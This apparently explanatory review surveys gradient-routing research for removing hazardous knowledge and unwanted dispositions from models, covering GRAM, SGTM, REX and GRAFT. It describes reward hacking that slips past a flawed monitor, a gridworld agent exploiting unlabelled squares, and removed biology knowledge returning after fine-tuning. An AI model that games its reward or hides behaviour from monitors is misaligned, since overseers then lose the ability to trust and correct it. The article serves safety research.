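When Cloud and colleagues announced gradient routing, one commenter argued that modular training had never been widely adopted because a combined model can share its parameters in whatever way works best. Another was unsure whether the overhead could ever fall below a factor of ten.

The first objection holds for modules that share too little. In Roland and colleagues' story experiment, a DEMix model scored only 0.25 on the core stories, because each expert had to learn basic English separately, some from very little text. GRAM's shared core avoids most of this problem, but the trade-off remains. When the researchers let the shared parameters learn from every restricted example instead of none, the score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on core stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics that were supposed to be removed.

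A factor of ten now looks far too pessimistic, at least at these sizes. SGTM's 5–6% compute penalty is significant on a large training run, but a developer could reasonably accept it. SGTM has a less obvious drawback for anyone who also wants an unrestricted version, because the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before ablation, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking and a larger region cut this to 30%, but they also lowered the penalty after ablation from 99% to 88%. Roland and colleagues also warn that GRAM would take significant engineering effort in production, which compute figures don't include.

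### What routing adds to filtering and adapters

In the 800-million-parameter test with complete labels, a simpler method matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did and, like GRAM, it took only one run. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general data only, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter for each restricted domain. A LoRA adapter has few parameters because it represents its change to a weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. The researchers note that the small amount of restricted data favoured LoRA, which may lack the capacity for longer training.

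GRAM did better in two situations. The first was using several modules together. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules switched on, whereas adding up four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every domain. Four GRAM modules therefore give 16 usable versions of the model, one for each combination. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

Roland and colleagues also tested missing labels by training 400-million-parameter models with labels removed from half the data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the shared model learned virology from it. GRAM ran and updated all its modules on unlabelled text. With the modules removed, its compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, and its ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). Absorption would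 explain the difference, though the researchers haven't tested this directly. They also had to shrink each module from about 10% of the MLP's width to 1.25% to get good results, so settings that work with complete labels may not work when some are missing.

A developer with reliable labels who needs only one restricted model has little reason to prefer routing to filtering. The case for routing depends on how bad real labels are, and they can be quite bad. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology content, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so filtering with it discards more than 8% of the training data.

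Filtering may also be a stronger alternative than these experiments suggest, because they filtered whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing documents, becomes more effective with scale and works with imperfect labels. However, it also raises the concern that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through, which is when absorption would matter most.

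### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, and so did Shilov and colleagues in their Spanish experiment. Absorption is easier when labels are missing at random, because the unlabelled examples resemble the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as hazardous chemistry discussed in slang, and the region may have learned nothing that helps it absorb that text.

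Some evidence suggests that routing can cope with missing labels. In the virology test, routing with only 20 labelled words still affected others. The Wikipedia labels came from a real classifier that assigned each article to a single topic, so biology in articles about medicine or farming went unlabelled. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested routing against systematic blind spots and in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among their open questions about removing knowledge.

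### Entangled knowledge

Better classifiers could reduce the problem of missing labels, but entanglement, where wanted and unwanted capabilities depend on the same computation, would remain even if every label were right. For example, much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that this favours routing over data filtering, since filtering out all the relevant data would leave a model useless at biology, whereas a region of the network might absorb only the more specialised knowledge. They claim only that routing would plausibly improve the trade-off between removing dangerous capabilities and keeping useful ones.

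SGTM's results on Wikipedia fit this modest claim. It removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more medicine and chemistry, but the 38% penalty on those subjects is still large. GRAM's domains were probably easier to separate, because a model can write good Python without having seen Lisp, and nuclear physics papers are a small, distinctive part of science. None of these experiments tested separating two uses of the same knowledge, such as designing a vaccine and making a virus more transmissible, and a clean separation may not be possible.

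### Larger models and later training

Roland and colleagues haven't shown that their results hold for models with more than 5 billion parameters, or that the separation survives post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave well. In their July 2026 announcement, they described the research as preliminary and said that Anthropic had not applied it to its production models.

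*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) applied a related method, REX, to larger models in post-training. It started from finished models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate had failed on finished models when its inventors tried it. The models were mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from the ones that hazardous text used more than general text did. They then trained the model so that hazardous text updated only the new experts and general text only the old ones, with extra loss terms that trained the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Finally, they removed the new experts and used a light round of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remained.

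In Qwen3.5, this cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. This loss shows entanglement too, since biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57–75% of the decline across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested. In another model, Intern-S2, most of the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy came from the RMU step. Removing experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%.

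To test post-training, Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions, and took the experts out again. With REX, Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score rose to 42.8%, while a version treated only with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3% under the same fine-tuning. REX worked less well on Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. So a developer can preserve much of the separation through ordinary fine-tuning by keeping the removable experts attached to absorb the relevant updates. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, and this comparison doesn't measure how quickly that person could restore the knowledge.

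### Re-deriving what was removed

Even complete removal might not last if the model can work the knowledge out again. A reader of the online post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both would still help. To restore virology through the prompt, a user might have to supply millions of tokens of virology text, which takes computation and gives the developer a chance to notice and intervene.

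That answer is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's servers. It doesn't help with a model whose weights are public, because nobody is monitoring the prompts. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to users who supply the missing information. The reply was also deliberately limited to knowledge supplied in the prompt. If a model could reconstruct the dangerous part from the general biology it was allowed to keep, it would need no suspicious documents. A gap in training therefore provides less protection as a model gets better at science.

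## Can a disposition or goal be localized and edited?

Removing a disposition should leave a model's abilities intact, unlike removing its knowledge of virology. Cloud and colleagues treat finding the shortest path to a red tile as a capability. They use "disposition" only for the further processing that makes the agent go to the red tile instead of a blue one. They speculate that dispositions will be easier to localize than capabilities, because a security researcher and a criminal hacker need much the same skills but use them differently.

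They expect the difficulty to come after ablation. Developers can repair a model that has lost some knowledge by training it a little more, but further training could bring a deleted disposition back. Without repair, the rest of the network has to handle the situations that the deleted region used to, and it may do so badly.

### Two goals in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues' first test on goals used an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but the overseer could see which one it had reached only if that square was labelled. The oversight level was the fixed probability that each of these squares had a label. The agent could see both squares and their labels, like an AI system that can tell when its overseers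 are able to check its work.

No reward function can specify the wanted behaviour here. The reward can depend only on what the overseer observes, and the overseer cannot tell an unlabelled diamond from an unlabelled ghost, so reaching either must give the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent does best by going to the closer unlabelled square. If the reward is zero or negative, the agent has no reason to go to an unlabelled diamond. When Cloud and colleagues penalised arriving at labelled ghosts and rewarded every other arrival, the agent learned to go to the ghost whenever it was closer and unlabelled.

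For gradient routing, they rewarded the agent equally for reaching either square and used the labels only to decide what learned from each episode. The policy contained two experts, each of which processed the whole grid, and a gate that mixed their outputs:

output = Γ(s) · E_diamond(s) + (1 − Γ(s)) · E_ghost(s)

Here s is the state of the grid and Γ(s) is the gate's value, between 0 and 1. When the agent reached a labelled diamond, only the diamond expert learned from the episode, and an extra loss term trained the gate to give that expert more weight. Episodes in which the agent reached a labelled ghost trained the ghost expert in the same way, and unlabelled episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed the gate at 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

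At 1% oversight, this agent did better than both the agent trained with the penalty and the agent trained only on labelled episodes. At 5%, it did about as well as those agents did with six times as much oversight. It needed both the gate and the routing. The experts specialised at first when the gate was fixed at an equal mix, but on average the specialisation faded. They didn't specialise reliably with a gate and no routing.

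The steered agent almost never headed for the ghost, but it still walked into the ghost when it was on the shortest path to the diamond. Switching off the ghost expert removed the agent's attraction to the ghost, but the researchers also wanted the agent to avoid it. Neither expert had learned to do this, because training had rewarded reaching either the ghost or the diamond.

### A mask for each kind of reward

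Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler (2025), in *Selective modularity*, a research agenda, proposed a more general version. They suppose that the true reward is a sum of terms, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and that the overseer observes each term only some of the time, possibly depending on what the agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the terms, so every parameter learns from the total. They would instead give each term its own mask. In a simple form, the update is

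Δθ = η · Σₖ mₖ ⊙ Rₖ ∇ log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate and Rₖ is the reward of type k. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the chosen action a more likely in state s, and mₖ selects the parameters that may learn from rewards of type k. If this worked, each region would hold a separate motivation, and developers could strengthen one or switch it off.

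Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler leave open whether such regions would settle into a stable division of labour. One reason to doubt it is that an honest answer is often also helpful, so both rewards reinforce the same action and both regions may learn the same reasons for it. The agenda also included a narrower project of letting a model learn reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend) inside one region and then deleting that region.

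### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues have since carried out a version of that project. Developers often use a monitor, a classifier that flags unwanted behaviour during training, and penalise whatever it flags. If the monitor has a blind spot, the penalty can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues' method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor only to route updates. It adds two equally large adapters, called retain and forget, to every MLP of a frozen pretrained model. Training then works as follows:

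1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on and receives the usual, flawed reward.
2. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled.
4. In parallel, the model practises with only the retain adapter on, usually in a separate "anchor" environment that offers no opportunity to hack.
5. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

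The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't receive. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged behaviour less than unflagged behaviour, and the monitor would in effect be part of the reward again. The anchor training addresses the problem that Cloud and colleagues foresaw by training the model to work without the part it will lose.

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles in Python. The automatic grader accepted several types of hack. The monitor caught every hack of one type and missed all the others. With a penalty on flagged attempts, the model stopped using the type the monitor caught, but on about 26% of attempts it used a type the monitor missed. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that this model never hacked.

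With GRAFT, the model used the caught type of hack on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Removing the forget adapter reduced hacking of all types to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when hacking was impossible. When Ward and colleagues instead updated both adapters on every attempt and then removed one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so routing accounts for most of the reduction.

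Inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT when only half the puzzles allowed hacking. In this method, the prompt includes a request for the unwanted behaviour during training but not afterwards.

The forget adapter had learned something broader than the hacks seen in training. On programming problems that the researchers had adapted to resemble the puzzle environment, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly using a type of hack that did not appear in its training. With the forget adapter removed, it hacked 9.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Ward and colleagues also tried five further versions with less familiar prompts, but in four of them the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the starting model.

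### Smaller and larger tests

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six small environments, each with a monitor that caught some types of hack and missed others. Penalising or discarding flagged attempts produced models whose hacks were almost all of the types the monitor missed. GRAFT led to the least hacking of any method they tested. It also improved the model's performance on the intended tasks, though penalising flagged attempts often improved it more. Models trained with GRAFT also hacked less than the penalised models when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could normally catch.

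These environments were too simple for good separate anchors, so the researchers used the same environments as anchors, with a penalty on flagged attempts. This meant the monitor did have some influence on the reward. Omitting anchor training reduced task performance almost to zero in two environments, though it had made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties backfire, and they did not measure how common such environments are in practice. Their monitors were simple rules, while a company would probably use a language model, whose mistakes are harder to characterise.

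The largest test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded examples. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a random fifth of the hacks. They then told the model to look for hacks on 99 new tasks. After GRAFT it never hacked. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and a model trained with GRAFT but without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT therefore kept out new hacking and also suppressed a tendency to hack that the model had before training. The researchers point out that this may be undesirable, because a model that ignores an instruction to hack is not following its user's instructions.

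Without the instruction, most methods, including GRAFT without routing, hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Why would undetected hacks disappear?

GRAFT never updates the retain adapter on flagged hacks, but it updates both adapters on unflagged ones, so the retain adapter could still learn from those. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why the retain adapter learned so little from them.

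The first explanation, preempted exploration, is that a model gains nothing by discovering other hacks if it already earns full reward from the ones the monitor catches. This fits the Qwen3-8B test, where the other types of hack never became common. It can't explain the fine-tuning test, where the data already contained unlabelled hacks, or the small environments in which the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

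Under the second explanation, inoculation, the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks likely, so each one produces only a small update. The third explanation is absorption, which Ward and colleagues define more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues did, to mean that the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. In the earlier toy model f(x) = (a + b)x, training b first left less error for the unlabelled example to correct, but that example still changed a and b by the same amount. Under the narrower definition, this was inoculation without absorption.

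The evidence for the narrower effect is weak. If the forget adapter were taking most of each update on undetected hacks, its gradients on them should be much larger than the retain adapter's. Shilov and colleagues had reported such a separation for knowledge, but Ward and colleagues found no strong separation in exploratory experiments. In their fine-tuning test, GRAFT did outperform an inoculation adapter, which developers train on labelled hacks alone and then freeze while they train the rest. This suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's results. But the test had only one run per method, and a forget adapter that keeps learning might inoculate better than a fixed one.

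Inoculation adapters have a weakness similar to GRAFT's. According to *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, they suppress unwanted traits more strongly than several alternatives, but the basic version retains the wanted trait less well. Adding gates that weaken the adapter during training largely solved this.

### When GRAFT fails

Unflagged attempts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the intended task may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one reason why GRAFT often does worse than a penalty on the task itself. Two LoRA adapters also add their changes to the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, the loss would have the same gradient with respect to both, and every unflagged attempt would update them in the same way. Real LoRA adapters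 are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues still found that they localized behaviour less well than separate MLP neurons.

GRAFT also fails if the model starts producing only hacks. In a harder version of one small environment, the model could not distinguish the prompts that allowed hacking from those that didn't, so it attempted hacks on all of them. It never produced the intended behaviour, so training had no good behaviour to reinforce. Penalizing hacking worked slightly better because it led the model to vary its behaviour.

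GRAFT fails most seriously when what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues swapped the types of hack that the monitor caught and missed in three of the small environments. In two of them GRAFT still removed nearly all hacking, which they think was because the monitor could still catch a substantial share of the hacks. In the third, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. GRAFT can therefore work when the monitor misses some hacks, but a developer who doesn't know what the monitor misses can't tell whether it misses too many.

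### Routing without labels

In a 2026 blog post that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, one researcher tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector, a direction in the network's activations computed here as the average difference between example hacks and honest solutions. An early version seemed to work, but so did a vector that contrasted vampires with werewolves, because the researcher had inserted hacks written by another model, and almost any meaningful direction could separate those from the model's own attempts. In a fairer test on Qwen3-4B, no label-free vector scored above 0.5 as a classifier (1 is perfect), while the best direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69.

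The researcher then used the same contrast to initialise two LoRA adapters in opposite directions, trained both without any routing, and removed the one that initially pointed towards hacks. The hacking rate fell from 0.529 to 0.195. But when the researcher reversed the two starting directions as a control, the final rate was 0.22, so most of the reduction may not have come from the choice of direction. Useful routing still seems to need a person or monitor that can recognise at least part of the unwanted behaviour.

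### Removing, selecting and rewriting

GRAFT removes a disposition, and fixing the gridworld agent's gate selects one. To rewrite a goal, a developer might edit the diamond expert so that the agent went to a third kind of square. This would be hard because each expert processes the grid separately, so it contains its own route-finding along with its preference and doesn't store the target in a separate place. Rewriting would be easier if a shared route-finder took its target from a small region, but nobody trained the agent that way.

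No one seems to have demonstrated rewriting a goal in a region chosen before training yet. The nearest attempts, the Craftax transplants in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* and the maze edits by Mini and colleagues, changed networks after ordinary training. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small agent that was trained by alternating rapidly between two very similar objectives and earned high returns on both. The researcher planned to look for the representations behind this behavior and edit them, perhaps to make the agent pursue a third objective, but reports no such edit.

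*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) covers edits that make trained language-model agents behave more benevolently or more harmfully by changing either their actions or their moral judgments of actions. Each edit specifies the inputs on which the agent's behaviour should change and is meant to preserve its behaviour on all others. This can correct a known response, but a goal also has to guide the agent in situations the edit doesn't specify.

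### Goals that serve many tasks

Reward hacking suits routing because a monitor can often recognise it in a single attempt. A tendency to gain resources or influence might help with a large share of tasks, and Cloud and colleagues note that many training objectives may reinforce it. If a monitor flagged every attempt that involved this tendency, much of the agent's competence would go into the forget adapter. If it flagged only the blatant cases, routing would have to generalise from those to the rest, which GRAFT failed to do in the swapped environment. A monitor would have nothing to flag if a goal led to the wanted behaviour throughout training and to something else only later.

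Abstract traits are also hard to label. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler point out that whether a sentence is honest depends on what the model believes, so a classifier that reads only the text can't always tell. Examples of dishonesty also teach the model many other things that developers may want it to keep. As one remedy, they suggest prompting or fine-tuning a model to show the trait, then training another model on its output while routing those updates to a region. The way this data is made supplies the labels, but the region may learn an acted version of the trait that has little to do with the one the model would develop by itself. When Cloud and colleagues announced the method, they were unsure which behaviour developers should localize in a realistic system, and when routing would be better than filtering or steering.

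### Can routing instil good traits?

A reader of *Selective modularity* asked whether routing could make models better at doing good when it is hard to tell what is good, as well as stopping clearly bad behaviour. The reply was that controlling where a model learns might control how it generalizes. For example, developers could restrict what a model learns from human feedback on mathematics to the region that represents mathematics, so that it learns less about exploiting human biases. Or they could train a model that lacks the concept of controlling its environment. If it earned a high reward by manipulating its surroundings, it might not be able to learn the general lesson that controlling its environment leads to reward.

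Both ideas are untested. They work by blocking bad lessons, so the model still has to learn good ones from the feedback. The same is true of GRAFT, where the model improved at puzzles through ordinary rewards for solving them. Routing could keep a good trait from being mixed up with a bad one, but if the model never shows the good trait during training, there is no update to route.
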